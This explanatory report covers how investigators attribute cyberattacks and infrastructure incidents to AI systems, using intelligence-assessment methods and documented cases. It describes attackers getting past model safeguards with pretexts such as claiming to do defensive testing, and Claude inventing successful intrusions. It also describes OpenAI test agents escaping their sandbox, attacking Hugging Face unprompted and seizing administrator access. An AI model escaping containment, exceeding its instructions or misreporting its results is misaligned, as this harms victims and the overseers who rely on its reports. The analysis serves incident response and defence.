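# Attributing cyber, electoral and infrastructure incidents to AI systems under uncertainty

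## What does it mean to attribute an incident to an AI system?

Attributing an incident means making a reasoned judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about what or who caused it. Investigators have long made such judgements about plane crashes and poisonings, and companies and government agencies employ people to trace computer intruders. AI systems complicate this work because many organisations now run AI agents, which use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little or no human input between steps. An agent can log in to a computer, change a setting or post a message much as a person would. When someone breaks into a network, false messages spread before an election, or a power grid fails, authorities may therefore spend days or months unsure whether an AI system took part, who ran it, and whether anyone told it to act.

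Suppose that a regional water utility goes offline. At three in the morning its pumping stations stop responding to the control room. Engineers find that a maintenance contractor's account, using the correct password, sent the stations several hundred commands in four minutes. The utility also has an AI agent of its own, bought from a vendor, which restarts equipment after software updates and has permission to use the contractor's account for that purpose. By breakfast a newspaper is reporting an "AI attack". That phrase runs together at least five questions:

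1. Was an AI system involved?
2. Which model was it, and which running copy of that model?
3. Who deployed it?
4. Did anyone instruct the harmful act?
5. Would the harm have happened without the AI?

Answering one of these questions reveals little about the others. The speed of the commands suggests automation, but a ten-year-old script with no AI in it can send several hundred commands in four minutes. Identifying the model doesn't narrow the search much either, because a provider may be running it for many customers at once. If the model is open-weight, anyone can run it from its published parameters without the developer seeing its use, so there may be no provider to ask. An investigator needs to identify the particular session, including its instructions and tools.

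Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe why the session is hard to find. The victim sees logins, network addresses and commands, none of which identifies a vendor or an account. The vendor keeps telemetry (records of what a system was asked and what it did) but sees only the calls to its model, and has no efficient way to pick out the relevant session. Neither side can link the attack to the session on its own. When agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the attack was attributed only once the two companies' separate investigations came together. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers pose the same difficulty and that existing methods are good enough for a single case, but they worry about the number of cases.

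"Who deployed it?" may have several true answers. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for AI agents that defend computer networks, divides operational authority between the organisation that authorises an agent and the supervisor on duty while it runs. It spreads responsibility for the system itself across AI vendors, model suppliers and outside security firms. The water utility, its contractor and its vendor could each have a role in that scheme. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents interact. In the case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents acted against their owners' interests, including by destroying files, and when agents triggered one another's actions, responsibility was spread across owners, users and designers.

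Whether the harm would have happened without the AI is a different kind of question, because no log records what would have happened otherwise. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. If criminals had been selling the contractor's password for a month, a human intruder might have stopped the same pumps by the weekend. The AI's involvement would then explain the timing of the outage, and perhaps its size, but not why an outage was possible.

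### Three routes to the same outage

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when an extortionist directs an agent to steal the contractor's password and stop the pumps. Malfunction means that an AI system fails at an authorised job and causes harm, as when the utility's own agent, told to restart every station after an update, gets the sequence wrong and locks them all. Unauthorised agent action means that an agent causes harm by doing something no person instructed or permitted. For example, the utility's agent is told to clear a fault at one station and leave the others alone, but it shuts down the others because that clears the fault. Loss of control is a severe form of unauthorised agent action in which people cannot promptly stop or correct the system.

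All three stories could leave the same entries in the utility's records: a valid login, a burst of commands and stopped pumps. They differ in the instructions behind the commands, and whoever ran the agent has those instructions.

The border between malfunction and unauthorised action is also blurred, because it depends on how precisely someone specified the agent's job. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute NIST, has a working category for harm caused by AI that covers misuse and malfunction. Under malfunction it lists both operational failures and "reward hacking", where a system meets the letter of its target while defeating the purpose. An agent that botches a restart and an agent that ignores its limits would probably both count as malfunctions. The difference matters a good deal to people responding to the outage,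 because an agent that has gone outside its job may have affected other systems that they need to check, whereas a botched restart is a fault in one known job.

There is no settled way to classify the hijacking of an AI system. For example, an outsider might plant text in a repair ticket, and a utility's AI agent might treat the text as an order and stop the pumps. Raunak and Cihon would classify this as an attack on AI, which they separate from harm that AI causes. Chocron and colleagues count it as unintentional harm, because the agent's operator meant no harm. Under the definition above, it is misuse, because a person deliberately used an AI system to cause harm.

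### What the evidence shows, what a government says, who answers for it

"Attribution" covers three activities with different standards: technical attribution establishes what the evidence shows, political attribution is what a government chooses to say, and legal attribution determines who is legally responsible for the harm. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) observes that which type matters depends on the decision-maker's goals, and that naming an ultimately responsible party raises legal and political questions in addition to the factual uncertainty.

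Governments often attribute incidents publicly without showing their evidence. In October 2016, two US agencies announced that the intelligence community was confident that Russia was behind the hack of the Democratic National Committee, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that their statement gave no evidence. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a survey of such statements by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some mentioned evidence or a likelihood. A government that makes no public attribution may still know who was responsible and prefer not to say.

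In the water case the three could easily differ. Investigators might establish only that the commands came through the contractor's account. A minister might nonetheless name a foreign state, or call the outage a technical fault. A court might hold the utility liable for leaving the account badly protected without deciding who or what sent the commands.

### A judgement with degrees

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) treat attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on several levels, and object to the common view that an attribution problem is either solved or not. Technical analysts ask how the intruder got in. Operational analysts ask what the attack consisted of and what sort of attacker it suggests. On the strategic level, senior analysts and leaders ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic level because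 a motive, unlike the means of entry, usually leaves no traces in a machine.

Other sources can narrow the gap. In the late 1990s, intruders entered US defence and research networks in a campaign that investigators named Moonlight Maze. Analysts combined the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspect buildings, and could then attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. The quality of an attribution also depends on the investigators' skill, the adversary's care and the time available, and Rid and Buchanan warn that political events may move faster than the investigation.

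The intent behind a cyberattack could be unclear even before AI agents existed. An attack that causes a minor power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. But Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that this account assumes a human operator directs each action. Some of the best clues in such an account are human habits. US prosecutors said that the machines of five Chinese military officers checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and paused at lunch. An AI agent need not keep such hours. And if nobody wanted the outage, there is no motive behind it for an investigator to find.

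Intelligence agencies grade their judgements by both probability and confidence. Probability is how likely a statement is to be true. Confidence is how well founded the judgement is, and hence how easily new information could overturn it. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, published in March 2025, gives each its own scale. In the United States, *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties words to percentages: "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 and "very likely" 80 to 95. It treats statements of confidence separately to avoid confusion. A research brief from the National Intelligence University reports that senior readers struggled with sentences that contained both. According to the brief, confidence depends first on the quality of the sources, and some criteria also include the assumptions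 made and the potential for deception.

On the first morning, analysts might judge it likely that an AI agent stopped the pumps, but with low confidence, because the judgement rests on the timing in one log. A week later, after seeing the vendor's records, they might still judge it likely, now with high confidence. The probability is the same, but an official can rely on the later judgement in a way that would have been rash on the first day.

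Probabilities also shrink when claims are combined. Suppose analysts see a 90 per cent chance that an AI agent sent the commands, a 75 per cent chance that, if so, it was the utility's own agent, and a 60 per cent chance that, if both are true, nobody instructed the shutdown. Each step is likely or better. But the whole claim, that the utility's agent did this unprompted, has a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.6, or about 40 per cent, which is "unlikely" on the American scale. A press statement that reports only the whole claim, with the confidence suited to its strongest part, will mislead even if each estimate is sound.

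### A framework with three levels

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a more formal scheme, the Tripartite Attribution Framework, for cyber operations that AI systems initiate on behalf of states. Technical attribution identifies the state whose system acted. It requires several independent forensic markers that point to the same state, none of which would suffice alone. Operational attribution identifies who deployed the system, and requires a documented authorisation identifying the unit or commander who configured and activated it. Command attribution determines whether the authorising commander knew, or should have known, what category of acts the system would carry out and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

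A finding at one level does not entail a finding at another. Malik and colleagues illustrate this with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges; NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage; and Volt Typhoon, an intrusion campaign in US infrastructure that American authorities attribute to China.

| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
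|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Strong | Unsatisfied | Unsatisfied |
| NotPetya (2017) | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon (2024) | Weak | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

The NotPetya row shows the rule at work. US prosecutors could point to reused code and to infrastructure that overlapped with an earlier Russian intrusion, yet no public document shows who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine. (Malik and colleagues also write that legal attribution is eventually resolvable in two of the three cases, which is hard to square with their own scores.)

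Of the five questions, the framework directly addresses only who deployed the system. It partly covers whether anyone instructed the act, but a commander can meet its command test by failing to prevent a foreseeable kind of harm, without ordering it. It traces the system to a state, but not to a model or running copy. It omits the other two questions. Malik and colleagues assume that an AI system was involved, and they never ask whether the harm would have happened without it. This weakens their examples, since Stuxnet and NotPetya were conventional malware, and the paper describes Volt Typhoon's movement through networks as "AI-driven" without setting out the evidence. The framework also applies only to states, so it would not cover a water utility whose own agent stopped the pumps. Whether a state is legally responsible for such a system is a separate question.

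### How people assign the cause

Voters, jurors and ministers will form a view of an incident's cause whether or not investigators have finished. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how British and American participants form such views. Everyone read an invented story in which bank accounts are hacked and money is lost. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability, and judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

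In the first study, 50 participants judged a case in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system chooses to hack bank accounts. They rated the AI's causality at 80 and the user's at 42. The second study, with about 160 participants (the reported counts do not quite add up), varied how much the AI decided. The effect size in brackets is the average gap between the two ratings divided by the spread of those gaps. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

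| Who decided what | Causality: AI / human | Blame: AI / human |
|---|---|---|
| Human set the goal and the illegal means | 62 / 82 (0.52) | 47 / 87 (0.96) |
| Human set the goal, AI chose the means | 80 / 51 (0.69) | 74 / 50 (0.48) |
| AI set both goal and means | 78 / 48 (0.58) | 73 / 49 (0.44) |

When the human ordered the hack, participants judged that the loss depended about equally on the human and the AI, but they blamed the human far more. Their view of whether the loss would have happened without the AI therefore did not determine whom they blamed. Causality ratings also did not differ significantly between cases where the AI had only picked an illegal method and cases where it had set itself a goal of gaining power, though an investigator would care greatly about that difference.

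Two of the later studies, each with about 160 participants, bear more directly on public blame. In one, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the order and a human carried out the hack. The human's causality rating was 84, compared with 62 for an AI that carried out the same order. In the other, they retold the story in which the AI chose the means, but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user's request was the same.

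That drop is the most troubling result for anyone who has to announce a finding, because it suggests that the wording of an early statement can shift blame by itself. But the evidence is limited to ratings of short stories about one kind of crime, and the halving comes from comparing groups recruited for separate studies. The stories also told participants exactly who had done what, which people don't know just after a real outage. Carro and Lagnado did not test what people conclude when the facts are missing, though missing facts seem unlikely to bring people's judgements closer to the forensic answer.

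## How do investigators tell whether attackers used AI in a cyberattack?

Investigators can look for evidence of AI use in the victim's logs, the AI provider's telemetry and the attacker's own computers, which hold the instructions, the software and often the stolen data. The table lists the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
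| Provider telemetry | The company that runs the model | What the attacker asked for and what the model did |
| Prompts and agent configuration | The attacker, until someone finds the server or recovers the files | What the person ordered and how much they left to the agents |
| Malware that calls a language model | The victim, or a security firm with a copy | That the attacker built a model into the attack, and sometimes whose model |
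| Speed and timing | The victim | That software probably did the work |
| Code or text that looks AI-written | The victim, or anyone with a copy | That a model may have helped to prepare the attack |

The ranking concerns only whether the attackers used AI, and how. Even excellent telemetry may leave their identity open.

### Records held by the provider

Telemetry can contain an attacker's requests word for word, with times and account details, and attackers sometimes reveal more than they intend. In 2025 an Iranian group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST asked Gemini, Google's AI model, for help with a script. The script contained the addresses of the group's control servers and its encryption keys, which enabled a broader disruption of the campaign, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.

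The records are less reliable as evidence of a user's purpose, because attackers lie to models. One China-linked user told Gemini that they were taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition, and reused the claim after it worked. MUDDYCOAST's members posed as students. An analyst can't tell an attacker from a real student by reading one such request, and needs a longer pattern of requests or a match with an actual victim.

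The account holder may also be a victim. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, dealt with several intrusions in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account and ran AI models at its expense. The worst bills reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Underground shops resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure use. If someone buys that access and attacks a hospital with it, the telemetry leads investigators first to the company whose credentials were stolen.

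An AI provider that wants to name a group usually has to compare its records with what others know. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Russia-linked hackers had used Claude against Ukrainian government agencies and drone manufacturers. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026), the company called its identification "consistent with" public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation that the US and UK governments link to Russia. This is a weaker claim than saying that the group is Midnight Blizzard. Anyone who wants to imitate the group can also use the public reporting to do so.

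### GTG-1002

The best-known case based on telemetry is one that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025. A group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

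Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The company could estimate this because it had both the requests and the model's responses. But the percentage depends on how an attack is divided into tasks, and a routine scan counts as much as a decision to steal a database. People chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, so they might bear most of the responsibility even if they did only a tenth of the tasks.

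Anthropic also found that Claude had overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. When an agent reports a successful break-in in its records, that is evidence that it tried, but investigators still have to check the victim's systems to confirm that it succeeded.

Outside researchers objected that they could verify very little. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders could use to search their own systems. Some critics doubted that Claude had done much that existing hacking tools could not do, and noted that Anthropic was describing the power of a product it sells. Anthropic also had to correct its first announcement, changing thousands of requests per second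 to thousands of requests, often several per second, and readers had no data to check either figure.

These objections weaken Anthropic's claim about the Chinese state more than its claim that somebody used Claude to attack these organisations. Anthropic directly observed the use of its own model, so it is unlikely to be wrong that Claude was used in the attacks. Its claim about the Chinese state relied on reasoning that it mostly kept private.

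Repeated reporting has since made the case look better corroborated than it is. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor, classes the case as realised harm based on press articles that repeat the 80 to 90 per cent figure, so it does not independently corroborate Anthropic's account. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* is more careful, saying that Anthropic's report "claimed" that a China-linked group had run the operation with minimal human input.

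### What attackers leave on their own servers

Outsiders rarely see the prompts and settings behind an attack, but in the autumn of 2026 several attackers left theirs exposed on the internet. Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, was searching the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform that divides a problem among AI agents. From about 2 October, he found about two dozen being used maliciously and could watch the agents work. Reuters independently examined one hacker's activity, and The Business Times published the Reuters account as *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*.

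This hacker, who wrote in Chinese, used agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan from 25 September. The instructions outlined the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful intrusion.

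The evidence is unusually clear on some points, including that AI agents did the work and that a person told them to. It includes the instruction itself, and investigators seldom get more direct proof that someone instructed a harmful act. It also shows how little the person did after that, which surprised Fagerland, who had assumed that such agents would need at least some supervision.

The evidence is weaker on which model the hacker used. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) that the tasks ran through a component named "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash". Fagerland inferred that the hacker had combined Claude Code with a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is plausible, but an operator can give a component any name. Claude Code can also send its requests to another company's model, so Anthropic might have no record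 of the campaign even if the name is accurate.

The count of victims rests partly on the agents' own records. Reuters identified victims from the Cairn data and contacted them. The home-appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a hack of a standalone support site. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was still investigating a report about a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses acknowledged breaches, and the other listed victims that Reuters contacted did not reply. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken, and *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* reports that The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions. GTG-1002 gives reason to treat "more than 100" as a good estimate, not a verified total.

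An exposed Cairn server is not evidence of a crime either. menow.fr's *Un pirate a confié à des agents IA une campagne* points out that some of the installations belonged to people doing legitimate security tests.

Exposed servers can also reveal how attackers used AI. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI analysed attacks on organisations in Japan and found a different use of AI on each of three other exposed servers. On the first, a platform had divided the work among 44 agents and tested at least 19 organisations. Each organisation had a report in the same format with an index of evidence, so TrendAI judged that the reports came from a structured process and were not an operator's notes. On the second, a person had led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning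 and tool-building. On the third, an experienced operator had used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

TrendAI remarks that the attackers were still "looking for unlocked doors", so a victim might have had trouble telling the three apart. The logs and command histories showed the differences between them, but TrendAI still could not say which models the attackers had used.

Attackers can fake this evidence by leaving a misleading file on a server they expect someone to find. Staging what Fagerland saw would be much harder, because he watched for days as agents attacked real companies, and some of those companies later confirmed a breach.

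### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described another exposed server. It hosted a system called exploit_agent, which connected several AI agents to commercial models and to models running locally. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, drafted an attack on that flaw and ran it. The server also held victims' data, password-guessing scripts, and scripts for installing webshells, small programs that give an intruder continuing control of a website. One script removed rival attackers' webshells.

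News outlets drew different conclusions from the report. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack that AI ran from end to end. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks only in the next three to six months. In the sentence Otto quotes, Google says that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". This is narrower than his headline, because finding a flaw and using it are only two stages of an intrusion. Someone also had to set up the system, and the published evidence does not show whether a person took over once the agents were inside.

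The evidence doesn't show how often the system succeeded. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that Google published no verified list of victims and no total of successful intrusions. The server held an analysis of Spectra, a WordPress plug-in, but that proves only that the system had examined Spectra's code.

The link to Russian speakers rests on Russian comments in the code. One comment, in a configuration file, was an instruction to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat. (The keys are the credentials that give software access to a model.) Google named no group or state. The comments make it likely that someone who worked on the system reads Russian, although a language model can write Russian comments for someone who doesn't know the language. They don't establish where the person who wrote the file lives, since millions of people outside Russia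 speak Russian, or whether that person also ran the attacks.

Still, a planted clue is probably not the best explanation here. People leave colleagues reminders about where to put the keys, and someone who wanted to frame Russia could have chosen something more conspicuous. "Probably a Russian speaker, low confidence" seems a fair reading. The comments don't support a claim that the Russian state was involved. The victim data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which gives some indication of the operator's interests but not their nationality.

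### Malware that calls a language model

Some malware contacts a language model while it runs. Google describes one such family, HONESTCUE, in which attackers experimented with using Gemini to generate code that downloads and launches further malware. An analyst with a copy of such malware can find the call to the model without anyone's cooperation. If the malware contains an access key, the model's provider can use it to look up the account and perhaps the requests sent.

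A call to an AI model in malware proves only that the attacker planned to use the model. The provider may have cancelled the API key before the malware ran, or the attacker may have stolen the key from someone else. An attacker could also add a call that does nothing, to make ordinary malware look more advanced. Any code the model writes during the attack may vanish when the machine restarts.

Most of the agents described so far ran on the attacker's side, so a victim could search every infected machine and find no trace of a model. An investigator in a hurry might also make the opposite mistake and conclude that the company's own AI tools had gone wrong. According to Help Net Security, a suspected North Korean group that Google tracks as MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE changed the settings of Claude Code inside companies it had broken into, so that launching the tool downloaded a backdoor. The group also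 named its stolen-access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant, to blend in.

### Speed and timing

Google reported that one financially motivated attacker used a set of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, the attacker had combined a coding chatbot with a prompt and prepared instructions for the agents. Without this additional evidence, the operation's speed would have been as ambiguous as the burst of commands at the water utility.

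Cybersecurity360 is similarly cautious about attacks on PaperCut print servers that followed the report of two flaws in August 2026. Clues suggested that the attackers might have used AI to prepare code and select targets, but a quick exploit does not prove that a model carried out every phase of the attack.

Attacks that use AI can also be slow. The agents that Fagerland watched needed nearly a day for each successful intrusion, a pace that a person could match. They were unusual in how many sites they worked on in the same few weeks, which a shop owner could not have seen from one server's log. An attacker who worries about looking automated can also slow the agents down or run them only during office hours.

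### Code and text that look machine-made

Analysts sometimes infer the use of AI from style, such as tidy comments on every step of a script. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says it found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw "that we believe was developed with AI". The words "we believe" mark this as an inference. Attackers copy code from other programmers, many of whom now use AI assistants, so signs of AI in a script don't prove that the attacker used it.

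A watermark is better evidence of AI use than style. The fake recruiters in the MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE campaign used profile photographs that carried SynthID, a hidden mark that Google's image tools add, which confirmed that AI had generated them. But attackers can choose tools that add no mark. They can also prompt a model to make its output look less like AI. A propaganda platform that Google investigated in August 2026 used prompts to add "intentional typos" and to give generated images the grain of a phone camera.

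Investigators may soon learn very little from finding AI-written material. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that one can now assume every attacker uses AI in some capacity. If he is right, an AI-written phishing email no longer distinguishes one group from another. Investigators learn more by asking how much of the attack AI carried out.

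### Older clues and false flags

Investigators have traditionally compared an attacker's language, coding style and level of skill with those of known groups. AI makes each comparison less reliable. Clumsy Japanese once suggested a foreign author, but the 44-agent platform that TrendAI examined could produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. If a model writes the code, it may not show the programmer's habits. Sophisticated technique used to suggest a trained team, but in one of the intrusions that Fagerland observed, the operator had written only a few lines. The agents found no weakness in a large company's public application, then searched for related systems, located a control panel and discovered a subtle flaw in it. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland told Reuters, using the slang for novices who run other people's tools.

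Investigators can't tell who is running an agent framework just by recognising it, because criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups are both experimenting with the same kind of freely available frameworks.

An attacker can also plant clues that point to somebody else, which is known as a false flag. The classic example, Olympic Destroyer, predates today's language models. In February 2018, this malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, knocking out wireless internet and the Games' website. Researchers soon found resemblances to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The security company Kaspersky found that a hidden header, in which Microsoft's software records the tools used to build a program, exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. But the header described older tools than the rest of the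 code required, because someone had copied it from the Lazarus malware. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, argues in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that sophisticated false flags used to take considerable expertise and resources, and that AI can help attackers imitate another group's style, language or choice of infrastructure. He gives no example of such an attack, and he and the other people quoted in the article all work for firms that sell security products. His argument is still reasonable, because a model could probably produce a convincing foreign-language comment in seconds.

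Olympic Destroyer also shows why an easily forged clue may not be enough to deceive investigators. The forged header failed because it conflicted with other features of the same program. An attacker who wants to deceive a well-equipped government must also worry about intercepted messages, payments and records at companies the attacker doesn't control. AI makes code and text easier to forge, but helps much less with forging this other evidence. Investigators are most at risk of being deceived in the first days, when they may have only the code and text.

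### When no provider has the records

When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators can't get telemetry from a provider, which is the best source of evidence, and there is no account for a provider to suspend. Because exploit_agent used local models alongside commercial ones, a provider's logs would probably have covered only part of what it did.

In a case from Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker used a program called Hermes Agent to look for weaknesses and attempt exploits, mainly with a DeepSeek model doing the reasoning. The agent accidentally started a file server in its own home directory, exposing its logs and settings. This allowed the researchers to reconstruct the attacker's tools and some of the targeting. Without that mistake, they would have had to rely on what the targets could see.

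Investigators may still find records when an attacker used an open-weight model, because people often rent these models from hosting companies, which may keep logs. Claims to have a private model can also be false. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Investigators therefore have reason to ask the large providers for records even when an attacker appears not to have used their models.

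### Noisier attacks and faster investigations

AI-run attacks are arguably easier to catch at present. Google's researchers write that the agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable identifiers and traces in code. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google has already deployed detection rules for ARTEX, a framework that the FBI says attackers have used since at least August 2026 against banks, hospitals, energy companies and others. Agents also try many things that fail, and each failure may leave a log entry.

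But the noise mostly shows that an automated tool is running. A rule that detects ARTEX will detect it no matter who is using it. The public cases also make AI use look easier to identify than it is, because so many of them were discovered through an unprotected server. Attackers who protect their servers are less likely to appear in reports. Google expects these attacks to become stealthier as the tools improve.

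Investigators also use AI. *The rise of rogue AI agents*, an account by the security vendor CultureAI, reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the timeline of its breach, in which no person had directed the agents to attack, in hours instead of days. Leading Western models refused to examine the attack files because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigation from misuse. Hugging Face did much of the work with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. So open-weight models, which can deprive investigators of telemetry when attackers use them, may also help investigators read the evidence quickly.

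On balance, it seems to be getting easier to show that attackers used AI and harder to show who they were. Faster analysis helps investigators with both, but it can't recover information that nobody recorded.

### How much rests on one publisher

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online dataset, lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Its introduction does not identify the compilers, but it does define their grades:

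| Grade | Incidents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The provider, victim, government or main investigator states that attackers used AI, with evidence such as telemetry or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible firm or agency infers it from traces such as AI-written code |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or an attacker's own claim |

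The grades measure the evidence that attackers used AI, not the evidence for who the attackers were. An incident can be graded "confirmed" without a check by a second party. Of the 289 incidents, 57 have two or more independent publishers and 201 have one. The compilers know the other 31 only through an incident database. Even if all 57 were graded confirmed, 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents would lack a second independent publisher.

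Providers and security firms choose which cases to publish and how much evidence to include, and both have products to sell. A single source can still be right, and a provider may be the only party able to see what happened. Outsiders often cannot tell which model to ask about, because the reports name a model in only 119 cases.

The dataset counts published reports, as its compilers stress, so it omits attacks that nobody wrote up. The category is also broad enough to include fraud with cloned voices and faked video calls. Of the 289 incidents, the compilers class 197 as cases in which the AI only assisted a person, 67 as semi-autonomous, and 25 as cases in which the AI ran the attack on its own. Recorded incidents rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, but some of that increase may come from researchers looking harder.

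## What happens when no one told the AI to attack?

No person ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when its agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and spent days attacking systems outside the test. The case is unusually well documented because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have each published an account.

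### What the victim could work out alone

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that "an autonomous AI agent system" drove from end to end. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, with thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived machines. It also thought the attacker's software looked like a security research tool, and both this inference and the one about an autonomous agent system held up.

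Hugging Face suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, but it was neither. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test. Hugging Face had pictured an attacker who had obtained a model, and did not mention that a developer might have lost track of its own.

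The name of an OpenAI server turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, though the published accounts don't say when anyone noticed it. This pointed to OpenAI, but attackers often work through machines they have already broken into, so OpenAI could equally have been another victim. OpenAI itself contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

For five days, the public knew only that an unknown party had entered an important AI platform, stolen cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Those facts were consistent with espionage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

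### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

An alert about OpenAI's own network led the company to the source of the Hugging Face breach. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, they kept attacking OpenAI's systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity that day. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, nothing at that point suggested a connection with the breach Hugging Face had announced.

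On 20 July, OpenAI's staff searched files from an outside storage account that the agents had used and found credentials for Hugging Face. They contacted Hugging Face, which had also come across the storage account and had already replaced two of the credentials because an intruder had stolen them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned of its role by asking for help with what looked like a separate problem.

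The matching secret credentials are strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident, since they were very unlikely to find the same ones by chance. They are weaker evidence about who was responsible, because a third party who had broken into both companies might have left the same traces. The agents' transcripts, which only OpenAI had, settled who was responsible by recording the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out before acting.

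The transcripts also contained most of the answers that Hugging Face could not provide. They identified the models and the individual runs, and included the original instructions, which told each agent to attack one test program through one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

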